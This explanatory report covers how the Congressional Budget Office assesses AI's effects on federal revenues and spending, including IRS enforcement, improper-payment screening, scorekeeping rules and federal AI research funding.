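# The Congressional Budget Office on Federal Use of AI and AI's Effects on the Federal Budget

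## The Congressional Budget Office and its work on AI

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is a nonpartisan agency of the United States Congress. It estimates the cost of proposed laws and projects the federal budget and the economy. In December 2024 it published its first report on artificial intelligence (AI), which surveyed how the technology could raise or lower federal revenues and spending. Since early 2026 its economic forecast has included a small productivity gain from generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code.

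Congress created CBO in 1974 to have budget figures separate from those of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the president. CBO serves committees and members of both parties. On March 11, 2026, its director, Phillip Swagel, testified about the budget outlook before a subcommittee of the Senate Finance Committee. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record Following a Hearing* contains the agency's replies to written questions that Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sent afterwards.

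CBO does not advise Congress on what to do. In *CBO's Current View of the Economy From 2026 to 2028*, CBO (2026) cites its mandate to provide "objective, impartial analysis" and adds that the document "makes no recommendations." Decisions to raise a tax or cut a program depend on values as well as costs, and both parties can use the same figures only if neither suspects CBO of taking a side. The agency's director kept to this role in October 2026, saying that growth alone would probably not stabilize the federal debt, which left changes in revenues and spending. In *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*, Ma (2026) quotes the director calling these "inherently political choices." CBO may therefore tell Congress that an AI tool for detecting fraud could reduce spending, but it will not recommend buying one.

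### The baseline, the cost estimate and the 2026 budget

Most of CBO's figures start from its baseline, which projects the budget and the economy for the current year and the next ten years, assuming that tax and spending laws generally stay the same. The February 2026 baseline reflects laws in place on January 14, 2026 (CBO, 2026). The economic forecast used for it reflects laws and economic developments up to December 3, 2025.

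The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *February 2026 CBO Baseline Webinar* (2026) describes how CBO builds that forecast. The agency uses an economic model for the first five years and estimates of the economy's capacity for the last five, and it consults a panel of outside economists. It usually produces two baselines a year but produced only one in 2025. CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes and calls its economic projections highly uncertain. Because Congress will change some of the laws the baseline assumes, the baseline is more useful as a fixed point of comparison than as a prediction.

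The figures below come from CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). They are projections for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 through September 2026) and, for comparison, the last year of the baseline. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the economy's total output.

| | 2026, billions of dollars | 2026, percent of GDP | 2036, percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenues | 5,596 | 17.5 | 17.8 |
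| Outlays | 7,449 | 23.3 | 24.4 |
| – Mandatory spending | 4,529 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| – Discretionary spending | 1,880 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| – Net interest | 1,039 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Deficit | 1,853 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Debt held by the public | 32,095 | 100.6 | 120.2 |

Outlays are the money the government pays out. They differ from the funding Congress provides, because an agency can take several years to spend what it receives.

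Eligibility and benefit rules in law determine mandatory spending. Anyone who qualifies for Social Security, the federal pension program, receives the benefit, and Congress does not vote on the total each year. Social Security ($1,666 billion in 2026) and Medicare, the health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over ($1,063 billion), make up three-fifths of mandatory spending. Congress sets discretionary spending each year in appropriation acts. It pays for the armed forces, most agencies' staff and computers, and federal research. Net interest is the interest the government pays on its debt minus the interest it receives, and its growth accounts for much of the rise in the deficit through 2036.

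These categories matter for AI because its costs and possible savings often fall in different ones. Agencies usually buy software with discretionary appropriations, while a tool that stops incorrect benefit payments lowers mandatory outlays. One percent of discretionary spending in 2026 is about $19 billion. One percent of mandatory spending is about $45 billion, which equals only about 2.4 percent of the year's deficit.

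A cost estimate is CBO's estimate of how one bill would change spending or revenues compared with the baseline. CBO wrote such estimates for AI bills well before it wrote a report on AI. CBO's *H.R. 4503, AI Training Expansion Act of 2023* (2023) covered a bill to extend AI training to federal managers. A larger bill, which followed in March 2024, would have required agencies to publish charters for the operation and transparency of their AI programs and written into law OMB's responsibility for government-wide AI policy. CBO's *H.R. 7532, Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act of 2024* (2024) put the cost at $6 million from 2024 to 2029, "subject to appropriation," meaning that agencies would spend the money only if Congress later provided it. The estimated effect on direct spending, CBO's term in cost estimates for mandatory spending, rounded to zero, and there was no estimated effect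 on revenues.

Cost estimates of this kind cover what a bill would make agencies do, and they count only changes from CBO's baseline. They therefore exclude the effects of AI adoption that CBO already expects without the bill. Even taken together, such estimates don't show how AI as a whole might affect the budget, so Congress needed a different kind of study for that.

### The December 2024 report

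The request came from the House Budget Committee. Earlier that year, on June 27, 2024, its members had held a roundtable on what AI could mean for the economy and for the government's own work. They heard from Jason Payne, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Federal, the part of the company that works with the US government, and from Andrew McAfee, a researcher at MIT's business school.

Members of the House Budget Committee hoped AI would save money. Its chairman, Jodey Arrington, said AI could help with both of his solutions to the country's fiscal problems, "reducing federal spending and growing our economy" (House Budget Committee, 2024). Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House's AI task force, wanted to use AI to find wasteful spending. The committee also counted over 700 uses of AI across federal agencies and more than 800 active AI projects at the Department of Defense. The Department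 of Energy had 179 and the Treasury had 14, including machine-learning estimates of the tax gap, the difference between the taxes people owe and the taxes they pay on time. The committee listed no costs or savings for any of these projects, so its counts don't measure AI's effect on the deficit.

CBO published *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy and the Federal Budget* on December 20, 2024. According to *AI Adoption May Reshape U.S. Economy and Federal Budget, CBO Report Finds* (Werner, 2024), an article from the AI-auditing firm BABL AI, the report defines AI as computer systems that can perform tasks traditionally requiring human intelligence, such as recognizing patterns and making decisions in complex situations. CBO had described AI in much the same way in its 2023 estimate for the training bill, and the committee also defined AI by reference to human intelligence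 at the roundtable.

This broad definition covers both the Treasury's machine-learning models and chatbots, which may affect workers differently. In passages that the House Budget Committee (2024) quoted, CBO wrote that generative AI can, at least to some degree, complement low-skilled workers within an occupation. Research on earlier forms of AI had instead found higher wages for some skilled workers.

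The committee called the analysis "qualitative." CBO described the ways AI could affect the budget but did not estimate dollar amounts. MIT's *CBO Report* (2024) notes that CBO drew on existing economic research, including work by Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two economists who study technology and jobs. At the time, there was little economy-wide experience with AI to measure. According to Werner's summary, only 5 percent of US businesses were using it in significant ways.

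CBO described two ways AI could affect the federal budget. One is through the economy. As businesses adopt AI, economic growth, employment, wages and the distribution of income may change, which would in turn change tax receipts and benefit spending. The distribution of income matters because the government taxes different kinds of income differently. In the 2026 projections, individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in about $4.6 trillion of the $5.6 trillion in revenues, and the corporate income tax brings in $404 billion. According to Werner's summary, higher productivity could raise profits and wages, and therefore tax revenues. But businesses' early investment in AI could temporarily reduce their taxable income, and workers who lose their jobs to AI could turn to federal support programs.

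AI could also affect the federal budget through the government's own use of it. Agencies could collect taxes and pay benefits more efficiently and provide better services. CBO again saw possible costs as well as savings. Better services might lead to larger budgets, "spurring federal programs to spend more to take advantage of the technology," according to the committee's December announcement. Some AI purchases might not add to total spending because they would replace other products. CBO's example was statistical software that agencies would otherwise have kept using.

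CBO concluded that the direction, size and timing of the budget effects are all uncertain. Uncertainty about size and timing is common in ten-year projections, but CBO also would not say whether AI would raise or lower federal revenues or spending. The gains that the committee quoted are also conditional. Revenues could rise if the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, was able to use AI to strengthen its audits and taxpayers' compliance. "Successful use" of AI against fraud could reduce improper payments, which are federal payments that should not have been made, were for the wrong amount or lacked the required documents.

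### The report and the Department of Government Efficiency

A month later the committee used the report to support a political initiative. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to modernize federal technology and software over the following 18 months. Two days later the House Budget Committee published a statement on the order. *President Trump Launches Government Modernization Effort Through DOGE* (2025) described AI as one of the key technologies that would make the government more productive "while reducing government spending," and presented the CBO report as the groundwork for that effort.

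Most of the statement's evidence consisted of the CBO quotations from the December announcement. In December, CBO's sentence about better government services had ended with a clause about programs spending more. In January, the committee dropped that clause without an ellipsis, removing the plainest warning in the quotations that AI could increase spending. Neither announcement quoted CBO's conclusion that the direction of the effects is uncertain.

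The committee acknowledged some of the uncertainty. It wrote that "much research needs to be done" on how best to apply AI, said that nobody knew how large the impact would be, and left the conditions in the IRS and fraud quotations intact. But a reader who knew the report only from the January statement would have taken it for a list of ways to save money. The report gives weak support to a program of cuts, because CBO listed savings as one possibility among several, put no dollar figure on them, and made no recommendation.

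### Generative AI in the 2026 forecasts

CBO next included AI in its economic forecast for the years through 2028, published on January 8, 2026. It projected that real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) would grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year in 2027 and 2028. CBO expected growth in those two years to be supported by the adoption of generative AI, through its effect on productivity, and by increases in investment and the labor supply that it attributed to the 2025 reconciliation act, a large tax and spending law. It expected lower immigration and the fading of the law's boost to demand to slow growth. CBO gave no separate figure for AI's effect, and it did not list AI among the causes of the slow job growth in the same forecast.

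The full baseline followed on February 11, 2026. CBO projected real growth of 2.2 percent in 2026 and an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. It again expected productivity to grow faster as more businesses adopt generative AI, but it also expected the labor force to grow slowly as the population ages. *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, puts the assumed gain from AI at only 0.1 percentage point. Projected growth after 2026 was about the same as in CBO's January 2025 forecast because other changes offset this gain.

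In these two publications, CBO says it expects AI to raise productivity, a question it had left open in 2024. AI's effect on the deficit also depends on who earns the extra income, what happens to interest rates and how the government itself uses AI. In the January forecast and the summary of the February baseline, CBO treats AI only as an influence on productivity and gives no figure for savings or costs from agencies' own use of it.

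The 1.8 percent projection remained the reference point into the fall. *Don't Count on Growth to Fix the Debt*, published by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget on September 24, 2026, used it to calculate how much faster the economy would have to grow to stabilize the debt.

A budget baseline projects only one path, in the middle of the likely range, but some economists have started to work with several. In July 2026 Douglas Elmendorf, who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015, published a working paper with the economists Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner that models the federal budget under four AI scenarios, ranging from broad productivity gains to large and permanent job losses. Elmendorf told The Center Square, a news service, that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effect on federal taxes and spending, even as its members debated AI safety and national security.

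## AI in tax enforcement and in checking benefit payments

The revenue gain that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) thought possible in 2024 would come from reducing the tax gap, and it depends on whether the IRS can use AI in enforcement. *How Changes in Funding for the IRS Affect Revenues* cites IRS estimates that taxpayers voluntarily paid between 82 and 85 percent of the taxes they owed from 2001 to 2021. CBO expects that rate to stay about the same through 2034.

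### From a risk score to collected tax

Most of the IRS's AI tools for enforcement analyze large numbers of tax returns and either give each one a risk score or recommend some for audit, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. An IRS official reviews the result and decides whether to go ahead with an audit. If so, an auditor examines the return, and the IRS assesses any extra tax at the end. A taxpayer who disagrees can appeal and then go to court, so the money from a complex case may arrive long after the AI tool flagged the return.

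AI mainly helps tax agencies choose which returns to audit. With a more accurate model, auditors examine returns with more unpaid tax, so the same staff collect more and spend less time on audits that end with no change in tax. The model raises no revenue unless the agency has auditors to examine the returns it selects.

For about ten years after an audit, individuals voluntarily pay more tax than people with similar incomes who weren't audited. Congressional Budget Office analysts assume in their estimates that after an in-person audit, this increase averages about 20 percent of the tax that the audit brought in. They also expect some people who haven't been audited to pay slightly more because an audit seems more likely. They assume no such gain from corporations, which in past research reported less tax relative to their income immediately after an audit.

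CBO combines these effects into a return on enforcement spending. Its benchmark is 6.4, meaning that an extra dollar spent on enforcement brings in about $6.40 over several years. CBO then adjusts the figure:

- New staff produce about 25 percent of the benchmark return in their first year, 75 percent in their second and the full return in their third.
- The return falls by 10 percent for every 10 percent increase in enforcement spending above about $10 billion, because the IRS pursues the most profitable cases first.
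- It falls by a further 3 percent each year after 2026 as taxpayers find new ways to avoid detection.
- It rises by 5 percent for every 8 percent increase in spending on taxpayer services and modern computer systems above about $3 billion.

None of these adjustments refers to AI, although spending on AI could count toward the last one. AI could also slow the decline in returns by finding new kinds of evasion sooner. But CBO expects taxpayers, who can also use AI, to adapt faster than the IRS.

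### AI projects and staff losses at the IRS

The IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from the 10 it reported in August 2022. The agency started 84 of the 126 between June 2022 and June 2025. The two totals exaggerate the growth because the IRS had begun 43 uses before August 2022 that it added to its internal inventory only in 2023 or later.

| Purpose | Active uses, June 2025 |
|---|---|
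| Efficiency of internal operations | 59 |
| Tax compliance and fraud detection | 43 |
| Taxpayer services | 24 |

The IRS was still developing 77 of the 126 AI uses in its inventory. Only 18 of the 43 uses for compliance and fraud, which could directly raise revenue, were in operation. More of the taxpayer services were ready. The agency's chatbots and voice bots handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, compared with over 5 million a year earlier. The inventory is a poor guide to the value of these projects because more than a quarter of the entries lacked an explanation of how the AI would benefit the agency.

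The IRS lost many of its AI staff in early 2025. Its research and analytics unit told GAO that it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time, about 10 percent of the unit's staff. The team that oversees AI across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its members. A separate technology team suspended support for 10 of its 11 AI projects. The IRS was also under a hiring freeze and had not worked out which AI skills it needed. It agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, including that it develop a plan for its AI workforce.

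Cuts elsewhere in the IRS may matter more for revenue. One official said the agency might not deploy a model that ranks returns for audit because the program might no longer have staff to conduct the audits. Officials also warned that, in the longer term, fewer audits would leave the IRS with less data to train new models or update old ones when tax law changes, since the models learn from the results of past audits.

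CBO's estimates show how much revenue depends on enforcement capacity. In 2022 Congress gave the IRS nearly $80 billion to spend through 2031, and the agency's plans for the money included AI to help narrow the tax gap. Later laws canceled or blocked about two-thirds of it. CBO had estimated in 2024 what cuts of three sizes would do through 2034:

| Funding canceled, billions of dollars | Revenue lost, billions of dollars | Increase in deficits, billions of dollars |
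|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 44 | 24 |
| 35 | 89 | 54 |

Larger cuts lose more revenue per dollar cut because the IRS would drop its least productive enforcement work first. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 7148, Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026) applied the same reasoning to a proposed cut of $11.7 billion. CBO expected fewer enforcement actions and a revenue loss of $38.6 billion from 2026 to 2035, or about $3.30 for every dollar canceled. AI would have to bring in that much over the decade to offset the cut. The IRS may still collect more with AI than without it, but the staff losses make it harder to meet CBO's condition that the agency be able to use the technology.

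### Improper payments and fraud

CBO said AI could reduce improper payments in the largest mandatory programs: Medicare, Social Security and Medicaid (the federal-state health program for people with low incomes). Some improper payments are due to fraud, which requires willful misrepresentation, but many result from honest mistakes by recipients, doctors or agencies.

The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Federal Improper Payments Total $186 Billion in FY 2025* breaks down the latest total:

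| Type of improper payment, fiscal year 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Overpayments | 153 |
| Payments that agencies could not verify | 14 |
| Underpayments | 10 |
| Correct amounts paid without following the rules | 8 |

Better checks could save money only on overpayments and perhaps on some unverified payments. Finding a missing document may lower the improper payment total without saving anything, and correcting an underpayment raises spending.

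The $186 billion also does not measure fraud, which GAO estimates separately. *Fraud and Improper Payments* (Thomas 2026), testimony by GAO's chief scientist, reports an estimate that the government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. GAO based that estimate on data for 2018 through 2022, a period that includes the pandemic relief programs. Agencies estimate their own improper payments, and some have failed to report legally required figures for certain programs.

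Medicare accounted for $57 billion of the 2025 total for improper payments and Medicaid for $37 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which does policy research for Congress, five programs have produced 77 percent of reported improper payments. The five programs are Medicare, Medicaid, unemployment insurance, the earned income tax credit for low-income workers, and Supplemental Security Income, which pays benefits to poor people who are elderly or disabled. Social Security pensions are not among them, so AI may save less there than the program's size suggests.

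### Screening claims before and after payment

An agency can check a claim before it pays, or it can pay first and try to recover the money later. The second approach, which investigators call "pay-and-chase," requires the agency to find the mistake, prove it and collect from someone who may have spent the money or disappeared. Federal law requires agencies to run recovery audits when they are cost-effective. Thomas told Congress that prevention is generally the more efficient use of resources.

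Machine-learning models can help prevent improper payments because they find patterns across many claims that look normal individually. For example, a fraud ring may submit thousands of applications in a short period using similar identifying details, or a medical provider may bill Medicaid for services that are implausible given the place or time.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, uses models on 4 to 5 million claims a day and has about 500 investigators. Without any ranking, each investigator would have 8,000 to 10,000 claims to review a day. The models pick out the most suspicious claims, but the number of investigators still limits how many cases CMS can pursue. The Congressional Research Service's *Health Coverage Provisions in One Big Beautiful Bill Act (H.R. 1)* (2025) notes that CMS already had analytic tools of this kind, such as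 its Fraud Prevention System.

Simpler checks also save money. The Treasury's Do Not Pay system compares payments with lists of people who are not eligible for them, including the dead. The Treasury says the system produced net benefits of $109 million in its first year of access to Social Security's full death records. Hall reports in *US federal agencies’ estimated improper payments rose to $186bn in 2025* that Congress made that access permanent in February 2026. The Small Business Administration used fixed rules, without AI, to find $4.7 billion in pandemic loans that went to ineligible borrowers or unauthorized uses. An estimate of AI's savings should therefore count only what AI finds that checks like these would miss.

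According to GAO, AI can add to such results only if agencies have reliable data and skilled staff. In *Fraud and Improper Payments*, earlier testimony to the Joint Economic Committee, Thomas (2025) explained that a model may need past payments labeled as accurate, improper without fraud, or fraudulent. If many labels are wrong, staff could spend more time correcting the model than they would save. Thomas was unsure whether government data are reliable enough and described a "severe shortage" of federal staff with AI expertise. Agencies also need experienced people to make the final decision on a flagged payment.

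### Delayed benefits and newly eligible people

When a model flags a correct payment, the person entitled to the money can receive it late or not at all. Thomas named small businesses and people on Social Security and Medicare among those at risk. A delay saves the government almost nothing, since it pays the same amount later. A wrongful denial lowers outlays, but the law also counts underpayments as improper payments.

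Better administration can also raise spending by finding people who qualify for benefits but don't receive them. For example, a 2023 federal rule eases enrollment in the Medicare Savings Programs, which help low-income people pay their Medicare costs. It requires states to treat information from applications for Medicare's drug subsidy as applications for this help, and it enrolls some people automatically. The House version of the 2025 reconciliation act would have delayed the rule until 2035. CBO estimated that the delay would reduce outlays by $85.3 billion from 2025 to 2034, so it expected easier enrollment to cost about that much.

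The same bill required states to check addresses and stop people from being enrolled in Medicaid in more than one state. CBO estimated that this provision would save $17.4 billion, about a fifth of the cost of the enrollment rule. Both measures rely on matching records, which AI could make cheaper, though neither depends on AI. AI would then lower spending if agencies used it to find ineligible recipients, and raise spending if they used it to enroll eligible ones.

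### An illustrative calculation

The following example uses invented figures for the model's performance and costs. Its payment error rate is loosely based on traditional Medicare, where 7.66 percent of payments were improper in 2024, according to the Reason Foundation's *Congress, states explore AI tools to fight Medicare, Medicaid fraud*. Because some improper payments are not overpayments, the example assumes that only 6 percent of claims are overpayments. Each claim is for $1,000, and the agency should pay nothing on the overpaid ones.

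| Step | Claims | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Claims screened before payment | 1,000,000 | 1,000.0 |
| Overpayments among them | 60,000 | 60.0 |
| Overpayments that the model flags (half) | 30,000 | 30.0 |
| Overpayments that reviewers confirm (90 percent of those flagged) | 27,000 | 27.0 |
| Remaining after removing the third that existing checks would have stopped | 18,000 | 18.0 |
| Remaining after providers correct a quarter of the claims and receive payment | 13,500 | 13.5 |
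| Cost of reviewing every flagged claim, at $50 each | 48,800 | –2.4 |
| Cost of the AI tool | | –3.0 |
| **Net savings** | | **8.1** |

The model flags 48,800 claims, including 18,800 wrongly, which is 2 percent of the 940,000 claims that are not overpayments. Reviewers clear all 18,800, so the providers are still paid, but later. The agency saves $8.1 million, less than a third of the $27 million in overpayments that reviewers confirmed.

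If the model wrongly flagged 5 percent of correct claims, net savings would fall only to about $6.7 million, but the number of delayed correct payments would rise from 18,800 to 47,000. Most of the harm from false positives would fall on recipients, with little effect on the budget. A shortage of reviewers would affect the budget far more. If staff could review only 10,000 of the flagged claims, chosen at random, and the agency paid the rest, it would lose about $0.7 million. A model that ranked the flagged claims well would improve on that result, but the tool would cost the same however few claims staff could review.

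### Which savings count in a cost estimate

The money an AI tool saves may not appear in CBO's cost estimate for the bill that pays for it. The Congressional Budget Office (2024) defines scorekeeping as the process of consistently measuring how proposed and enacted laws change spending, revenues and deficits. CBO, OMB and the congressional budget committees follow common scorekeeping guidelines, which they can change only if all of them agree, according to the text published by the White House (2025).

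Under Guideline 14, when a law provides mandatory funding to administer or manage a program, its official cost includes that funding but excludes any resulting increase in revenue or decrease in mandatory spending. The rule is meant to stop lawmakers from using "possible, but uncertain, savings" to offset spending in the same bill, according to CBO, as quoted by the Penn Wharton Budget Model (2023), a research group at the University of Pennsylvania.

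In the example above, a bill that provided the $5.4 million for the tool and the reviews as mandatory funding would have an official cost of $5.4 million, even though federal spending would fall by a net $8.1 million.

The guideline applies only to funding increases. If Congress cancels mandatory funding for the IRS, CBO counts the lost revenue. As the Penn Wharton researchers point out, increasing and cutting IRS funding therefore both appear to raise the deficit. Under Guideline 3, a related rule for annual appropriations, the effect on mandatory spending does not count when Congress adds or removes money for an existing program that prevents errors and fraud. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, calls this a "hole" in the rules that discourages Congress from funding such work.

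That criticism is persuasive where an agency has a long record of what its spending yields, as the IRS does with audits. CBO's caution is easier to defend for new AI tools. If Congress had counted revenue in advance from the IRS's audit-ranking model, it might have spent money that the agency now may never collect. The exclusion also applies only to the cost estimate. Once a law on IRS funding takes effect, CBO includes all of its expected effects in the baseline, so revenue gains from AI could improve the projected deficit without appearing in the official cost of the law that funded the AI.

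Section 112204 of the House's 2025 reconciliation bill would have required the health secretary to use AI by January 2027 to find and reduce improper payments in traditional Medicare. The secretary would have had to seek contracts with an AI vendor and data scientists and recover improper payments where practicable, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 112204* (2025), part of a database of AI laws and proposals. Starting in 2029, the secretary would have had to report to Congress each year and explain any failure to halve the error rate from the year before. The bill would have taken $12.5 million from each of Medicare's two trust funds to pay for the work.

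CBO estimated that the provision would increase outlays by $25 million, with no savings and no effect on revenues, although the error rate was supposed to halve every year under the bill. The Congressional Research Service table that lists this estimate includes no explanation. Guideline 14 would explain the lack of savings, because the $25 million was mandatory funding for administration, so the estimate is not evidence that CBO expected the tools to fail. The Medicaid address check in the same bill also included $30 million in administrative funding, yet CBO estimated that it would save $17.4 billion. CBO probably treated the two differently because the address check placed new legal duties on states, while the Medicare provision mainly paid for tools to enforce existing rules. The Senate Finance Committee left the AI provision out of its June 2025 draft, according to a Congressional Research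 Service comparison of the two texts.

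## Federal spending on AI tools, research and computing

Federal agencies buy AI tools, and Congress funds AI research and the computing power it requires. Whether this adds to total federal spending depends on what the AI replaces and which part of the budget funds it.

### When buying AI raises total spending

An agency that buys an AI tool may stop paying for something else, as in CBO's 2024 example of statistical software. If the new product costs about as much as the old one, total spending barely changes.

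An AI tool that makes an agency more efficient doesn't automatically lower federal spending. Suppose Congress gives an agency $100 million for the year, and a $1 million AI tool lets its staff finish the same work for $6 million less. The agency will usually spend the net savings of $5 million on other work, such as clearing a backlog, so its outlays stay at about $100 million. The public may get better service, but the deficit falls only if Congress lowers the appropriation. Until then, CBO's baseline would not show a saving, because CBO generally projects discretionary funding by adjusting the latest appropriations for inflation.

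A fixed appropriation also limits costs. If an AI tool turns out to be expensive, the agency has to cut other spending or ask Congress for more money. Some agencies cover their operating costs from fees and sales instead. CBO (2024) estimated that the 2024 AI governance bill would cause almost no net change in direct spending by these agencies, because most of them can adjust what they collect when their costs change.

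Medicare and Medicaid have no such fixed limit, because their spending is mandatory. If Medicare agreed to pay for an AI tool that reads medical scans, every use would add to mandatory outlays unless it replaced another payment or prevented more expensive care. A Department of Veterans Affairs hospital, which depends mostly on annual appropriations, would have to fit the same tool into its budget. In the statements quoted by the House Budget Committee, the CBO gave only a general warning about AI-based care, that better services could lead programs to spend more.

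### What the spending figures count

For *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Brookings Institution, 2026), Denford, Dawson and Desouza searched federal contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and found 1,743 new contracts from September 2023 through March 2026. Agencies had obligated, or legally committed to pay, $7.2 billion under these contracts, which had a potential value of $91.8 billion. Most of that potential value comes from contracts that price each order separately, so the government will owe the money only if it places the orders.

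These totals cover two and a half years, although Denford and colleagues call them the 2026 budget. Spread evenly, the $7.2 billion comes to about $2.9 billion a year, or 0.15 percent of discretionary spending in 2026. The search can undercount spending because it misses AI features in ordinary software contracts, and overcount it because it includes the full value of any contract that mentions AI among other work.

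The Department of Defense accounts for $90.7 billion of the potential value of federal AI contracts, almost 99 percent. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the agency that runs Medicare, accounts for $138 million. By this count, civilian agencies' AI contracts are too small to noticeably affect the deficit.

Congress has also funded defense AI outside the annual appropriation acts, providing roughly $1 billion in the 2025 reconciliation act. That total includes $200 million for AI and automation to speed up audits of the Department of Defense's financial statements. The act provided the money directly, so it counts as mandatory spending. Some of it may also appear in the contract totals once the department signs contracts.

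The White House has pledged $5 billion to boost AI in federally funded scientific research, but the president's senior science adviser told lawmakers in July that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Agencies need new appropriations or money redirected from other research to carry out the pledge, which does not itself add to outlays.

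| Amount, billions of dollars | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 7.2 | Legal commitments under contracts described as AI, September 2023 to March 2026 |
| 91.8 | Potential value of the same contracts, including orders not yet placed |
| About 1 | Defense AI funding in the 2025 reconciliation act, available over several years |
| 5 | White House pledge for AI in federally backed research, July 2026 |

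These amounts overlap and cover different periods, so adding them together would not give a total for federal AI spending.

### The CREATE AI Act and the national research resource

The CREATE AI Act would establish in law the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing power and data. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, launched the NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. Its partners include NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to the federal news site GovExec (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer reintroduced the bill in March 2025. The House Science Committee approved an amended version 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026, according to LegiScan's running record of the bill, *US HB2385* (2025).

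CBO does not appear to have published a cost estimate for the CREATE AI Act. The version introduced in 2025 specified no funding amount and relied on private contributions, according to the Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025).

The cost of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) could vary widely. A federal task force asked Congress for $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023). NSF later planned to spend $35 million a year for up to five years on a NAIRR operations center, Tech Brew (2025) reported. A spending bill that the House passed included $30 million for NAIRR, about 7 percent of the yearly amount the task force requested, according to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*.

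NSF opened the operations center in September 2026, and GovExec reports that the resource is becoming a permanent part of the agency's research infrastructure. NSF can therefore run the resource without the CREATE AI Act as long as Congress keeps appropriating money.

### CBO's estimates for other AI bills

CBO estimated the cost of H.R. 5351, a bill to expand NSF's support for AI education. The bill would pay for scholarships and fellowships, research on AI in education, a pilot program for schoolteachers and an outreach campaign. CBO assumed that the bill would become law near the start of fiscal year 2027 and that Congress would appropriate the full authorized amount every year. It projected the pace of spending from that of similar programs.

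| Millions of dollars | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,055 | 5,275 |
| Estimated outlays | 42 | 359 | 644 | 823 | 907 | 2,775 |

CBO expected another $2.1 billion in outlays after 2031, so the five-year cost is little more than half of what the bill authorizes. If Congress appropriated less than the authorized amount, NSF would spend less.

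Most of CBO's other estimates for AI bills are much smaller. CBO (2024) estimated that a bill requiring the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to issue voluntary guidelines on AI systems would take one person's work and cost $270,000 in 2025, and $1 million in total from 2025 to 2029. Based on the cost of similar reviews, CBO (2026) estimated that yearly reports on financial crime involving AI would also cost $1 million in total from 2026 to 2031. In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), CBO estimated a higher cost of $35 million over the same period for a bill against the theft of American AI models.

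CBO has not estimated the discretionary cost of many AI bills. CBO's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) lists five AI bills from the House Science Committee, and CBO's table for the Senate Commerce Committee that month lists seven more. All 12 are marked "not estimated" for spending subject to appropriation. One of them would have authorized $10 million for an AI center at NIST, but CBO did not estimate how or when the agency would spend it. Only one bill would have affected revenues or direct spending, by raising less than $500,000 over ten years from penalties on companies that broke new AI rules. Adding up CBO's published estimates would therefore understate what these bills could cost.

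The proposed amounts have since grown. In 2026 Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the authorization for a federal AI center to $100 million, then withdrew it, according to the House Science Committee.

### From research funding to productivity

CBO's cost estimate for the AI education bill covers only what NSF would spend. Ordinary cost estimates leave out changes in the size of the economy, so they exclude any growth that research produces. *Preliminary Analysis of How Federal Investment in Nondefense Research and Development Affects* (2025), a July letter to two House Democrats, describes how CBO estimates that growth. The method uses averages for all nondefense research, more than half of which is biomedical, rather than figures specific to AI. It excludes defense research, which accounted for $99 billion of the $187 billion the government spent on research and development in 2024.

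CBO expects agencies to spend about three-quarters of a year's research funding within two years and the rest within seven. Productivity then rises slowly, because new researchers need training and new ideas take time to become products. The effect of each dollar grows for 15 years after an agency spends it and lasts nearly three decades. After that, output remains higher than it would have been, but the research no longer adds to growth.

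CBO also estimates that each extra federal dollar leads the private sector to spend another 25 cents on research and development.

The following example applies these averages to a $1 billion appropriation for AI research in fiscal year 2027.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Outlays in 2027 and 2028 | About $750 million |
| Remaining outlays, through 2033 | About $250 million |
| Share spent on labor, including training (62 percent) | $620 million |
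| Share spent on research capital, such as knowledge and intellectual property (33 percent) | $330 million |
| Share spent on other investment (5 percent) | $50 million |
| Additional private research spending | $250 million |
| Largest productivity effect from the money spent in 2027 | About 2042 |
| End of that money's contribution to growth | Mid-2050s |

An actual AI program could spend the money far more slowly. The AI education bill authorizes the same amount every year, so each year's outlays divided by that amount give the share of one year's funding that NSF would have spent by then. That share is 4 percent after one year, 34 percent after two and 86 percent after five. At that pace, NSF would spend only $340 million of the $1 billion in the first two years, and most of the productivity gains would also come later.

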